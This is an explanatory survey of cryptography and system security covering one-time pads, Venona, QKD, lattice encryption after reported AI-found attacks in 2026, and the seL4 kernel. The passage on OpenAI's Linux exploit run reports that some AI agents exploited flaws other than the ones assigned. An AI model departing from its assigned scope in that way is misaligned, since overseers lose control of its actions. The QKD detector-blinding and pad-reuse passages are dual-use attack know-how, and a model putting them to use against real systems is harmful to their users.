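The recipient recomputes the tag and rejects the message if the result differs from the tag received. With $p = 13$, $a = 5$ and $b = 3$, the message 4 gives $5 \times 4 + 3 = 23$, and the tag is 10, the remainder when 23 is divided by 13.

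A forger who intercepts this pair knows one point on a secret line. Exactly one $b$ fits each of the 13 values of $a$, so all 13 values remain equally likely. To pass off another message $m'$, the forger needs the tag $t + a(m'-m)$. Each possible tag corresponds to exactly one value of $a$, so all 13 tags are equally likely too. In general, a single forgery succeeds with probability $1/p$, and $N$ tries succeed with probability at most $N/p$, however much the forger computes. With $p = 2^{127}-1$, a billion tries a second for a century would have a chance of about 2 in $10^{20}$.

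As with the pad, the secret numbers can safely be used for only one message. If the sender reuses them for the message 9, the formula gives 48, which leaves a tag of 9 after division by 13. The forger now has two points, (4, 10) and (9, 9), and can calculate $a = 5$ and $b = 3$ and then tag any message. In practice, Poly1305, a tag that protects much web traffic, uses a longer formula of the same kind but derives its one-time numbers from an ordinary cipher, so its guarantee is computational.

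### The Venona project

During the Second World War, Soviet diplomats and spies encrypted their telegrams with one-time pads. A clerk used a codebook to turn words into numbers, then added random digits from a page of the pad. For a few months in early 1942, probably under the pressure of the German advance, the Soviet organisation that made the pads printed about 35,000 pages twice. The duplicate pages went into pads for different users.

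Reuse is fatal because subtracting one ciphertext from the other removes the key:

$$c_1 - c_2 = (m_1 + k) - (m_2 + k) = m_1 - m_2.$$

Suppose the sender of DQMCT reuses the key QCVJM to encrypt a second message as JQYJK. An eavesdropper can now test guesses about the first message by working out what the second would be if each guess were right.

| Guess for the first message | What the second would then be |
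|---|---|
| NORTH | TODAY |
| SOUTH | YOGAY |
| COAST | IOMZK |
| ABORT | GBAYK |

This works because two English messages have 2 × 3.2 = 6.4 bits of redundancy at each position, and the shared key supplies only 4.7 bits of uncertainty to hide them.

The US Army began studying the telegrams in 1943, in a project later named Venona. Its codebreakers used punched-card machines to compare thousands of trade messages and found signs that some pages had been used twice. They still had to reconstruct the codebook, which took years. In December 1946 the linguist Meredith Gardner read part of a 1944 telegram that listed scientists working on the atomic bomb. Later decryptions helped identify the physicist Klaus Fuchs as a spy.

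The codebreakers eventually read about half of the Soviet security service's New York telegrams from 1944, but under 2% of those from 1942. They could not read telegrams encrypted with pages used only once, and Shannon's theorem implies that no later computer will be able to with the ciphertext alone. The false assumption was that each page existed in only two copies, one for each end of the link. This made the printing works part of the pad's trusted computing base, because a clerk in New York could follow every rule and have no way to notice that someone else had the same page.

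### Quantum key distribution

Quantum key distribution (QKD) is another way to get shared random keys to both ends. According to Technopolis' *Quantum key distribution research report* (2026), a study for the British government based on 38 interviews, most systems in use follow BB84, a design that Charles Bennett and Gilles Brassard published in 1984.

The sender, Alice, transmits single particles of light. She encodes a random bit in the polarisation of each particle, using one of two settings, an upright or a diagonal pair of directions, chosen at random. The receiver, Bob, measures each particle with one of the same two settings, also chosen at random. If his setting matches Alice's, he gets her bit; otherwise his result is random. They then publicly announce their settings (not the bits) and keep only the bits for which their settings match.

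A theorem of quantum mechanics shows that an eavesdropper cannot copy an unknown quantum state. If she measures each particle Alice sends to Bob and passes on a replacement, she picks the wrong setting half the time, and half of those replacements give Bob the wrong bit, so 25% of the bits Alice and Bob keep disagree. They compare a sample to detect these errors. If they check 100 bits on a perfect line, the probability that this eavesdropper causes no error is $0.75^{100}$, or about 3 in $10^{13}$. Subtler attacks and noisy lines need a longer proof, in which Alice and Bob use the error rate to estimate how much an eavesdropper could know, then either compress the key until that knowledge is negligible or abandon the key.

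The procedure assumes that Bob is talking to Alice. An attacker who can impersonate each to the other can run one exchange with Alice and another with Bob, so Alice and Bob have to authenticate their public messages. *The debate over QKD* (Renner and Wolf, 2023) points out that a short shared secret is enough to do this with information-theoretic security, using tags like those above, so QKD turns a short shared key into a long one. The paper adds that users can rely on ordinary computational authentication, provided nobody breaks it during the exchange. An attacker who records everything and breaks the authentication years later learns nothing about the key.

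The proof also assumes that the equipment behaves as described. In 2010 Lars Lydersen, Vadim Makarov and colleagues showed that they could control the detectors in two commercial systems by shining bright light into them. The light stops a detector from responding to single particles, so it registers only pulses above a certain strength. The eavesdropper measures Alice's particles as Bob would, then sends Bob a bright pulse encoding her result. If Bob chose the same setting as she did, the whole pulse reaches one detector and registers. If he chose the other, the pulse splits between two detectors, and each half is too weak to register. Bob ends up with exactly the eavesdropper's bits and sees no extra errors. In 2011 another group built the complete attack and took the entire key from a working link in Singapore.

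Makers can add sensors that detect such light. Later designs remain secure even if the attacker controls the detectors, but they still rely on trusted light sources. Renner and Wolf are more hopeful about device-independent QKD, which needs only minimal assumptions about the equipment, but they describe the technology as preliminary.

Government security agencies are unconvinced by QKD. The US National Security Agency, which sets the rules for networks that carry classified data, called it impractical for those networks (NSA, 2020). The NSA's *Quantum key distribution and quantum key cryptography* still advises against QKD unless developers overcome a list of limitations, which Renner and Wolf quote in full. QKD leaves authentication to other methods. It needs special hardware, and over long distances it needs relay stations that hold the key and must be trusted. Engineers find it hard to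 confirm that a real device matches the theory. Anyone who disturbs the line can also stop the key exchange.

The NCSC's *Quantum networking technologies*, published in August 2025, goes further and states that the British agency will not support QKD for government or military use. It recommends post-quantum cryptography (algorithms designed to resist quantum computers), which the next section covers. The NCSC accepts that QKD with pre-shared authentication keys can work in some controlled environments, but considers such keys too hard to distribute and manage at scale. The Swedish Armed Forces' *Position paper on quantum key distribution* likewise says that QKD has only niche uses at present.

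Renner and Wolf reply that the agencies are comparing a temporary weakness with a permanent one. They rate the understanding of QKD's implementation security as "bad" today but expect it to improve with experience. The security of post-quantum algorithms, by contrast, rests on problems that people have so far failed to solve. SIKE, a candidate in the US standards process, was broken in 2022 using a single core of an ordinary computer, within months of being named as an alternative for standardisation. *Applicability of QKD* (2023), from Terra Quantum, a company with a commercial interest in the matter, also argues that the NSA's scepticism is poorly justified.

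In November 2026 Anthropic published a theoretical quantum attack on the mathematics behind two post-quantum standards. According to MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*, independent reviewers found that the attack falls far short of breaking either standard, and the NCSC still urged organisations to move to the new algorithms.

The two sides mostly disagree about which assumption is more likely to be false. For someone choosing equipment today, the agencies have the better case, because attackers have already beaten commercial QKD hardware and the remedy Renner and Wolf propose is not ready. Renner and Wolf's objection to unproven mathematics still holds for secrets that must last for decades. A user can combine the two methods by adding a QKD key to a post-quantum key, the same way the pad adds a key to a message. The sum stays unknown to an eavesdropper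 as long as either key does. Most of Technopolis's interviewees expected QKD to serve as such an extra layer, and the only current uses Technopolis could identify were in research, testbeds and pilots.

### Computers that have to use the plaintext

All these guarantees concern what an attacker can work out from the data they see, whether a ciphertext, a single share or a tagged message. They protect an email in transit or a stored backup. But a server searching mail or a bank's computer adding up a balance normally needs the readable data in its memory. An attacker who controls that machine, or reads its memory through a side channel, can copy the data without breaking any cipher.

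Secret sharing partly avoids this problem. If the three holders also have shares of a second secret, each can add their two numbers, and the results are shares of the sum. By exchanging messages in more elaborate steps, they can carry out any computation without reassembling the inputs. This needs several machines that an attacker cannot take over together, but a flaw they share in their operating system may let the attacker into all of them at once. It is also slow, and somebody still has to type in the data and read the answer.

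*Should Quantum Key Distribution be Used for Secure Communications?*, by the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, warns that spending on QKD should not come at the expense of defences against current attacks, the vast majority of which do not exploit weaknesses in cryptography.

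## Lattice encryption after the AI-found attack of November 2026

The one-time pad needs a key as long as the message, so nearly all encryption in use has short keys and relies on the difficulty of finding them. This includes lattice encryption, which is replacing older methods across the internet. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published a quantum attack found by one of its models. The attack is far from practical, but it has made cryptographers less sure of an assumption that most web traffic now depends on.

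### The energy needed to try every key

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information releases at least $kT \ln 2$ of heat, where $k$ is Boltzmann's constant and $T$ the temperature. At room temperature this is about $2.9 \times 10^{-21}$ joules. A computer that tries keys one after another normally overwrites its last result each time. If it erases just one bit per key, trying every 256-bit key takes at least

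$$2^{256} \times 2.9 \times 10^{-21} \approx 3 \times 10^{56} \text{ joules}.$$

The Sun gives off about $1.2 \times 10^{34}$ joules a year, so the search would use about $10^{22}$ years of its output. The Sun's total lifetime is about $10^{10}$ years.

For a 128-bit key, the same limit is only about 270 terawatt-hours, roughly three days of the world's electricity generation. Such a search is still out of reach because real computers use vastly more energy per key than Landauer's minimum, but the obstacle is engineering rather than physics.

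Reversible computers are an exception to Landauer's limit. Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that a computer can in principle do any calculation without erasing anything, by keeping its intermediate results and then running the steps backwards. Such a computer has no minimum energy per key, but it would still have to try $2^{256}$ keys, which would take about $4 \times 10^{51}$ years at a billion billion keys a second.

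A quantum computer could take fewer steps. Lov Grover's 1996 search algorithm finds one key among $N$ in about $\sqrt{N}$ steps, so a 256-bit key needs about $2^{128}$. At a billion steps a second, one machine would need about $10^{22}$ years. The steps have to follow one another, and a million machines sharing the work would be only a thousand times faster than one. Bennett and colleagues later proved that no quantum algorithm can do much better if testing candidates is the only way to learn anything about the key.

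These figures limit what an attacker can do by search, but they don't rule out shortcuts. RSA, the best-known older public-key system, shows how much less work a shortcut can take. Its public key contains the product of two secret primes. Trying every possible divisor of a 2,048-bit product would take more than $2^{1000}$ steps. The number field sieve, a cleverer factoring method, needs roughly $2^{112}$. A quantum computer running Peter Shor's 1994 algorithm would need a few billion operations, or about $2^{32}$.

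### Why nobody can prove that there is no shortcut

All encryption with short keys needs one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse on typical inputs. Multiplying two large primes seems to be one, but nobody has proved that any such function exists.

A proof that one-way functions exist would also prove that P and NP differ, which researchers have failed to do for over fifty years. Anyone who guesses the input of a one-way function can check the guess quickly by computing the function. If P equalled NP, every problem whose answers are quick to check would also be quick to solve, so no function would be one-way. Even a proof that P and NP differ wouldn't be enough, because it would show only that some instances of some problems are hard, and a cipher is secure only if nearly every randomly chosen key is hard to find.

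Cryptographers use reductions, proofs that anyone who can break a cipher can also solve a well-studied problem. Hundreds of researchers can then study that one problem rather than the details of each cipher. But a reduction doesn't prove that the problem is hard. If the problem turns out to be easy, the cipher may be worthless even though the proof is still valid.

### Learning with errors

For lattice encryption the problem is called learning with errors, and a small example shows how it works. Suppose Bob picks two secret numbers, 3 and 5. He works modulo 17 and publishes four equations that the secrets $s_1$ and $s_2$ nearly satisfy:

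- $4s_1 + 7s_2 \approx 14$
- $11s_1 + 2s_2 \approx 8$
- $6s_1 + 13s_2 \approx 15$
- $9s_1 + 10s_2 \approx 10$

The exact right-hand sides would be 13, 9, 15 and 9. Bob has added a random error of −1, 0 or 1 to each.

Anyone could use school algebra to find the secrets from two equations if there were no errors. Because of the errors, an attacker who treats the first two equations as exact gets 11 and 3, which are far from the true values. Putting 11 and 3 into the third equation gives 105, which leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 17, instead of something close to 15.

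Alice can use the equations to send Bob a single bit. She adds up a random selection of them, say the first, third and fourth, and gets $2s_1 + 13s_2 \approx 5$. To send a 0, she sends this unchanged. To send a 1, she adds 8, about half of 17, to the right-hand side, making it 13. Bob knows that $2 \times 3 + 13 \times 5$ leaves 3, so he subtracts 3 from 13 and gets 10. The errors can add up to at most 3, and 10 is much closer to 8 than to 0 or 17, so he reads a 1.

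The four equations determine the secret, because only the pair 3 and 5 fits every equation to within 1. A computer can find that pair by testing all 289 possible pairs. In the smallest version of the real standard, the secret is 512 small numbers, with about $2^{1437}$ possible values.

The exact right-hand sides that the possible secrets produce form a regular grid of points called a lattice, which gives lattice encryption its name. Bob's published numbers lie just off one of these points, and the attacker has to find the nearest point to recover the secret. Anyone can do this by eye in two dimensions, but in hundreds of dimensions the best practical methods take time that grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

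Oded Regev introduced the learning with errors problem in 2005. He proved that anyone who could solve random instances of it could use a quantum computer to find unusually short vectors in every lattice of a related size, including the hardest ones. This reduction means that typical instances are hard if finding such vectors in the hardest lattices is hard for quantum computers, but nobody has proved that it is.

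### Structured lattices and the two standards

A table of random numbers for a 512-dimensional version of Bob's equations would have 262,144 entries. To save space, the standards divide the table into square blocks and generate each block from its first row. Each later row is the row above it moved one place to the right, with the sign of the number that wraps round reversed. For example, if the first row is (5, 2, 7, 1), the next three are (−1, 5, 2, 7), (−7, −1, 5, 2) and (−2, −7, −1, 5), so 4 numbers determine all 16 entries. The length of a block's row is the degree $n$, which is 4 here and 256 in the standards. The number of blocks along each side of the table is the rank $k$.

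Lattices built this way are called structured, and those built from fully random tables are called unstructured. The smallest public key in the structured standard takes 800 bytes, compared with 9,616 for FrodoKEM, an unstructured scheme with a similar security target. But Ogilvie (2026), in *On the Concrete Hardness Gap Between MLWE and LWE*, showed that attackers can use the symmetries of structured lattices at realistic sizes to do better than the best comparable attack on an unstructured lattice.

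The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published two structured-lattice standards in 2024, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Two computers can use ML-KEM to agree on a secret key over an open line, then encrypt their data with an ordinary cipher such as AES. ML-DSA produces digital signatures, which let anyone check who issued a message or software update and that nobody has altered it. The two standards are meant to replace RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography. *NoMod* (2025) explains that a sufficiently robust quantum computer could use Shor's algorithm to efficiently solve the mathematical problems those older systems rely on.

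About 70% of browser traffic to the network company Cloudflare already uses ML-KEM, according to *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026).

### The attack published on 30 November

Anthropic released four papers with results from an internal research version of Claude. One describes a quantum algorithm for some of the structured-lattice problems behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA. For a fixed rank $k$, its running time is

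$$n^{O(\log n)} = 2^{O((\log n)^2)}.$$

Mathematicians call this quasi-polynomial. It grows faster than any fixed power of $n$ but far more slowly than an exponential. The $O$ leaves a constant in the exponent unspecified, and whether the attack matters depends on that constant. If it were 1, with logarithms to base 2, then $n = 256$ would give $2^{64}$ operations, which a large quantum computer might one day be able to perform.

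The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG) is a panel of cryptographers formed as rumours about the papers spread. Its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) estimates that attacking the smallest versions of the standards would take far more than $2^{1000}$ quantum operations, even on assumptions that favour the attacker. If the formula above accounted for all of those operations, its hidden constant would have to be more than 15.

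The table compares the new attack with older ones using invented but reasonable numbers. In the table, the older attacks take $2^{0.6n}$ operations, which roughly matches the usual estimates for the smallest version of ML-KEM, and the new attack has a constant of 16.

| Degree $n$ | Older attacks | New attack |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | $2^{154}$ | $2^{1024}$ |
| 1,024 | $2^{614}$ | $2^{1600}$ |
| 4,096 | $2^{2458}$ | $2^{2304}$ |
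| 16,384 | $2^{9830}$ | $2^{3136}$ |

The new attack is faster than older attacks only at sizes nobody uses, and with the true constant those sizes would be even larger. The designers of the standards also never planned to raise $n$. The stronger versions of ML-KEM keep $n = 256$ and raise the rank from 2 to 3 or 4, which makes the new attack much slower.

CIRG also reports that Anthropic found no better attack on mainstream lattice systems using conventional computers, and no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices. The other three papers strengthen the theory behind unstructured lattices. CIRG counts all this as meaningful evidence in their favour. That seems right, but the strength of the evidence depends on how much effort went into the models' search for attacks. CIRG therefore asks AI companies to publish what they attempted, what withstood those attempts and how much effort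 they made.

Martin reported that as of 1 December no independent mathematician had checked the proofs. Anthropic published versions in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step, but only AI models had compared the Lean statements with the papers (a weakness discussed in the section on AI-written proofs). CIRG's cost estimate also relied partly on AI models. According to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption*, Keegan Ryan of the security firm Trail of Bits pointed out that nobody can test such an attack because the machines that would run it don't exist yet.

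There is good reason to wait for the human check. In April 2024 Yilei Chen announced a much stronger result, a quantum algorithm that would have solved learning with errors in polynomial time for an important range of settings. Within days, Hongxun Wu and Thomas Vidick independently found a bug in the ninth step, and Chen withdrew the claim (Schneier, 2024, *New Lattice Cryptanalytic Technique*). According to fprox's *Is Some Lattice-Based Post-Quantum Cryptography Broken?*, another claimed attack, by a researcher named Simon, also left lattice schemes unbroken. A check in Lean would probably have caught a bug like Chen's.

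### "Nothingburger" or milestone

Rumours had circulated for two weeks before the release, including false claims that RSA had been broken. Afterwards, according to The Block, Mert Mumtaz, who runs the cryptocurrency infrastructure firm Helius, called it all a "nothingburger". The cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi, who had seen a draft and thought the result very significant, complained that Anthropic had let fear build without telling people that their current systems were safe. Anne Neuberger, a former White House cybersecurity official, said that if the results hold up, they show that AI will shape cryptography and should help design future standards.

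Mumtaz is right about the danger today. Inquisitr's *Anthropic says Claude models found theoretical attack on post-quantum encryption* (2026) reported an MIT cryptographer's statement that the attack would need quantum computers "larger than the Earth". But trust in ML-KEM has always rested on years of failed attacks rather than on a proof, and an attack has now partly succeeded against the structure that makes the standard efficient. Anthropic called this a limited signal that more weaknesses could turn up, and said it was somewhat less confident in the standards over the long run.

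How much less depends on whether researchers can reduce the hidden constant. Justin Drake, a researcher at the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, said that large constants have tended to disappear. One exception is the theoretically faster way to multiply matrices that Don Coppersmith and Shmuel Winograd published in 1987, which is still too slow to use at any practical size. CIRG expects improvements soon but leaves open whether they will ever reduce the computation a real attack needs. Free Press Journal's *AI Fear* reports that Vadim Lyubashevsky of IBM, a CIRG member who helped design both standards, told Fortune that the gap remains very large.

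Government agencies responded by urging a faster move to the standards that Anthropic had just studied. In a statement of 3 December, NIST (2026) said it remained confident in the standards and told organisations to speed up their migration aggressively. The day before, the NSA had published an advisory for systems that handle classified or military data (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). New purchases for those systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms from 1 January 2027. An executive order had already moved the federal government's deadline for completing the transition from 2035 to 2030.

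Staying with RSA out of worry about lattices would replace a remote risk with a much nearer one. A quantum computer could break RSA with a few billion operations, whereas the new attack on ML-KEM needs more than $2^{1000}$. The NSA also warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later, according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*.

In its announcement, the NSA referred to discoveries by frontier AI companies that affect encryption now in use, and said that several companies had shared details with the government. Sabin (2026), in *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings*, likewise reported that private warnings preceded the announcement. The NSA did not name the companies, so outsiders can't tell whether it has seen more than Anthropic's papers. In a joint statement, the NSA and two other US bodies said that the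 recent advances pose no "immediate and widespread threat".

### Other attacks found with AI in 2026

Four months earlier, Mythos Preview had found a more damaging attack on HAWK, a different lattice scheme. HAWK is a candidate for a future NIST signature standard, and by May it was the only lattice scheme among the nine remaining candidates. Its private key is a hidden transformation between two lattices. Daniël van Gent and Ludo Pulles had shown that an extra symmetry of the lattice, if anyone found one, would let an attacker work in about half as many dimensions (The Hacker News, 2026). Mythos Preview found such a symmetry. When the computation an attack needs grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, halving that number reduces the computation to roughly its square root.

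Experts had reviewed HAWK for over two years. The model found the attack in 60 hours at a cost of about $100,000, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says its Mythos model found vulnerabilities in cryptographic algorithms*. One of its agents dismissed the idea as infeasible before another made it work. The human in charge was not a lattice specialist, and Willison (2026) notes that this person contributed mainly by telling the model not to give up and to find something worth publishing. No product used HAWK, so the attack did no harm. NIST's long public competitions are meant to catch this kind of failure.

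Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported a second finding the same day, an attack on AES. Press reports in August of a weakness in a much-studied system probably refer to this one. AES with a 128-bit key encrypts data in ten rounds, and cryptanalysts practise on versions with fewer. According to The Quantum Insider's *AI Finds New Weaknesses in Cryptographic Algorithms, Anthropic Says*, Mythos Preview's attack on seven rounds is 200 to 800 times faster than earlier ones, and the researchers spent weeks validating the model's results. An 800-fold speedup is equivalent to shortening the key by less than ten bits, and the attack doesn't extend to the full ten rounds.

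Attacks on RSA have also improved. The largest RSA number factored grew from 829 bits in 2020 to 896 bits in 2026, though by the standard formula for the number field sieve, the larger number takes only about seven times as much work. By the same formula, a 2,048-bit number takes about 30 billion times as much work as an 896-bit one. Quantum computers are the greater danger. Craig Gidney of Google estimated in 2025 that a machine with under a million imperfect quantum bits could factor a 2,048-bit number in less than a week, down from his 2019 estimate of 20 million quantum bits. AI tools have since helped researchers optimise such attacks further.

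### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

The result with the widest theoretical reach concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether $n$ variables can be set to true or false so that every condition in a list holds. Each condition requires at least one of three options, such as "$x$ is true, or $y$ is false, or $z$ is true". Trying every setting takes $2^n$ steps. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed that every algorithm needs at least $2^{cn}$ steps, for some fixed $c$ above zero. This became known as the Exponential Time Hypothesis, and hundreds of papers assumed it to show that other problems are hard.

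OpenAI announced on 26 October that one of its models had refuted it. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a blog post by the theorist Lance Fortnow, gives the running time of the new algorithm for $n$ variables and $m$ conditions as

$$(n+m)^{O(1)} \; 2^{O(n \log\log n / \sqrt{\log n})}.$$

Because $\log\log n / \sqrt{\log n}$ shrinks towards zero as $n$ grows, the exponent eventually falls below $cn$ for every fixed $c$, but extremely slowly. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the best version of the paper's algorithm tries every possibility unless the input has at least $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, so it offers no advantage on any input that fits in a computer.

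Theorists have largely accepted the result, although its formal review was unfinished in early November. OpenAI published a Lean proof of a slightly weaker bound, and Szeider found that the Lean statement correctly expresses the intended claim. Anthropic released its own paper, and Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali each wrote simpler proofs. Fortnow had not verified the argument but thought it safe to assume that the Exponential Time Hypothesis is false. Impagliazzo, Paturi and Ryan Williams agreed to examine the proof but stressed that nobody should take their involvement as certification, according to Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial*. On 7 November, *Exponential Time Hypothesis Disproof by AI Awaits Expert Verdict* (2026) still described the question as open. By the end of the month, CIRG called the result a refutation without qualification.

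Researchers have already used the algorithm to build attacks on structured lattices that run on conventional computers. CIRG describes these attacks as only slightly faster than exponential. The algorithm does not show that P equals NP, and Fortnow points out that it gives nothing new for many other hard problems, such as finding the shortest route through a set of cities.

The evidence for the hypothesis was that able people had tried for 27 years to find a faster algorithm and failed. The evidence that ciphers are secure is of the same sort. A long record of failure is now somewhat less reassuring, because the people who failed didn't have these models to help them, but that doesn't make AES or ML-KEM weak.

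### Combining algorithms

CIRG recommends hybrids, which combine the keys from two exchanges based on different mathematics. A user can combine a QKD key with a post-quantum key in the same way. If each scheme in a hybrid has a 5% chance of failing within twenty years and the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is 0.25%.

But the hybrids in common use don't help against Anthropic's attack. Most pair ML-KEM with an older elliptic-curve exchange, which protects the traffic if somebody breaks ML-KEM with an ordinary computer. The new attack needs a quantum computer, and any quantum computer large enough to run it could also break the elliptic-curve exchange. To guard against a quantum attack on structured lattices, the second scheme must also resist quantum computers. It could be FrodoKEM or HQC. HQC is based on error-correcting codes, and NIST has chosen to standardise it. Both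 need more data per connection than ML-KEM. CIRG wants NIST to standardise more such alternatives, even if they are somewhat less efficient.

### Signatures from hash functions

Digital signatures can be made without lattices or algebra, using only a hash function, which turns any input into a short, random-looking number that nobody knows how to reverse. To prepare to sign one bit, Alice picks two random secrets, $x_0$ and $x_1$, and publishes their hashes. She signs a 0 by revealing $x_0$, or a 1 by revealing $x_1$. Anyone can hash what she reveals and compare it with the published value, and a forger would have to reverse the hash to produce the other secret. To sign a long message, Alice first hashes it to 256 bits and then signs each bit with its own pair. She can use the pairs only once, because a second signature would reveal more of the secrets and let a forger combine them to sign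 other messages. NIST's standard SLH-DSA uses a more compact version of this scheme and joins a huge number of one-time keys in a tree, so one 32-byte public key covers them all.

Hash-based signatures rest on close to the weakest assumption possible. John Rompel proved in 1990 that secure signatures exist if and only if one-way functions do, so if every hash function failed, no digital signature of any kind would be secure. Hash-based signatures are larger, however. The smallest SLH-DSA signature takes 7,856 bytes, compared with 2,420 for the smallest ML-DSA one. The extra size hardly matters for firmware, which a device checks once when it starts up.

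Drake said the November result vindicated Bitcoin's and Ethereum's plans to rely on hashes alone for their future signatures. But hash-based signatures can't replace ML-KEM, because they don't let two strangers agree on a secret key. Systems that compute on encrypted data also mostly depend on lattices, and Vitalik Buterin, Ethereum's co-founder, said they "desperately" need an alternative, at least as a backup.

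### Larger keys and replaceable algorithms

CIRG also advises organisations to use the highest security level each application can support. For ML-KEM, this roughly doubles the public key, to 1,568 bytes. Raising the rank helps against every attack known so far, including the new one, but it would do little against a truly efficient attack. Doubling the length of an RSA key, for instance, makes an attack with Shor's algorithm only about eight times more work.

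If an algorithm might fail, its users need to be able to replace it, an ability engineers call crypto-agility. According to MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems*, the NSA wants operators to inventory where they use public-key algorithms and to have equipment with enough memory and processing power for later algorithms. The hardest parts to change are the keys and signature checks built into chips, which a maker may never be able to update after sale. The NSA tells buyers to get those right first, and to isolate and monitor old systems that they can't fix immediately.

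Agility also brings a risk, because an attacker on the line may trick two computers that support several algorithms into choosing the weakest. Researchers demonstrated this in 2015 with an attack called Logjam, which pushed web connections down to 512-bit keys left over from American export rules of the 1990s. TLS 1.3, the current version of the protocol that protects web traffic, authenticates the whole negotiation so that both computers detect any tampering. Operators also have to switch off old algorithms once the new ones work.

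Replacing a weakened algorithm protects signatures better than it protects secrets. If ML-DSA began to look weak in 2035, software makers could move to SLH-DSA before anyone forged an update. But an intelligence service that recorded an ML-KEM connection in 2026 could decrypt the recording whenever an attack became practical, and no later upgrade would prevent that. Data that must stay secret for decades therefore needs a strong hybrid from the day it is sent. Organisations that can deliver keys by hand can avoid the problem by using AES with 256-bit keys and no public-key exchange, but they would have to guard and distribute those keys much as users of a one-time pad do.

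## The seL4 kernel and DARPA's helicopter test

Every cipher depends on a computer to keep its key secret. The operating system's kernel controls which programs can read the memory that holds the key. It also shares out processor time and passes data between programs and hardware. To do these jobs, the kernel runs in a privileged mode of the processor, where it can read or change anything in memory. Ordinary programs run in a restricted mode and make requests to the kernel, known as system calls, for anything that mode does not allow.

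An attacker who takes over the kernel gets the same power. They can copy the key, then edit the log that would have recorded the theft. Containers, which companies use to keep many customers' programs apart on one machine, all share a single kernel, so one flaw in it can open all of them. Cybernews' *Onslaught of Linux kernel bugs forces cyber pros to rethink security boundaries* reports that researchers counted 5,976 published vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel during 2026 and no longer regard containers as a security boundary. (The Linux kernel team gives a number to almost any fix that might affect security, so many of these are minor.)

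In October 2026 OpenAI had AI agents search the 7% of Linux's 40 million lines of code that matter most for security and that ordinary users can reach. The agents found 948 separate flaws and wrote a working exploit for each that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. The run cost $1,279 per exploit, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026). In an early run, 20 of 200 successful exploits used an unknown flaw other than the one OpenAI had assigned.

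### A small kernel with explicit permissions

Researchers in Sydney designed the seL4 kernel so that they could prove it correct. It is a microkernel, meaning it does only the jobs that need the processor's privileged mode. Drivers, file systems and network software make up most of the Linux kernel, but on seL4 they run as ordinary programs. As a result, the kernel is only about 10,000 lines of code, and an attacker who takes over a driver gets only that driver's permissions.

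On Linux a program normally has all the rights of the user who started it, so a game can open that user's tax records. On seL4 a program can do nothing without a permission for a particular object, such as a page of memory or a channel to another program. The kernel stores these permissions in its own memory, so programs can use them but can't forge them. A camera program with permissions only for its own memory, the camera and one channel to the radio program can't even make a system call that refers to the autopilot's memory. seL4's designers call these permissions capabilities, and the CHERI processor, which has its own section, builds a similar idea into pointers.

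### Refinement

The central proof about seL4 shows that the kernel can do only what its specification allows. Computer scientists call this refinement. A simple example is a queue that holds up to $N$ items.

The specification treats the queue as a list. The operation *put* adds an item to the end, or returns "full" if the list already has $N$ items. The operation *take* removes and returns the first item, or returns "empty" if the list has no items.

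The program keeps a queue in an array of $N$ slots, $a_0$ to $a_{N-1}$. It also stores $h$, the slot number of the first item, and $c$, the number of items. The items sit in consecutive slots and wrap round from the last slot to slot 0. If there is room, *put* stores the new item in slot $(h+c) \bmod N$ and adds 1 to $c$. If the queue isn't empty, *take* returns $a_h$, changes $h$ to $(h+1) \bmod N$ and subtracts 1 from $c$.

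The prover first states which list each array stands for:

$$\text{list} = [a_h, a_{h+1}, \dots, a_{h+c-1}] \text{ with indices mod } N, \qquad 0 \le h < N, \quad 0 \le c \le N.$$

At the start, $h$ and $c$ are both 0, which represents the empty list. The remaining step is to prove, for each operation, that if the array and the list match beforehand, the program gives the same answer as the specification, and the array and the list still match afterwards.

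For *put*, if $c = N$, the list has $N$ items, so both return "full" and nothing changes. If $c < N$, the numbers $h, h+1, \dots, h+c$ are at most $N$ consecutive numbers, so no two fall in the same slot. The new item therefore doesn't overwrite an old one, and reading the array from $h$ gives the old list with the new item at the end. The argument for *take* is similar.

The match holds at the start and each operation preserves it, so by induction it holds after every possible sequence of operations. This argument doesn't depend on the value of any item or the order of the calls, so it also covers sequences that nobody thought of.

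Suppose $N$ is 200 and the programmer stores $h+c$ in an 8-bit variable, which wraps round to zero after 255. If the first item is in slot 150 and 120 items are waiting, the sum should be 270 and the new item belongs in slot 70. The variable holds 14 instead, so the program overwrites an item waiting in slot 14. Like the FFmpeg flaw, this error could easily escape testing, because it happens only when the queue holds at least 57 items. Someone writing the proof would get stuck at the addition, unable to show that the sum stays below 256.

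A proof that a program matches its specification doesn't show that the specification is right. If the users wanted a full queue to drop its oldest item, a program that returns "full" is wrong for them even though it matches its specification. Trustworthy Systems' *The Proof* warns that a formal proof shows what its writers stated, which may not be what they meant.

### From the specification to the machine code

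The seL4 team did this in three layers. The first, the abstract specification, describes what each system call does but not how. For example, its original version let the kernel pick any program that was ready to run. The second is an executable model, derived from a prototype in the programming language Haskell, that specifies the data structures and algorithms. The third is the C code. Using the proof checker Isabelle, the team proved that the model refines the abstract specification and that the C code refines the model, so the C code also refines the specification.

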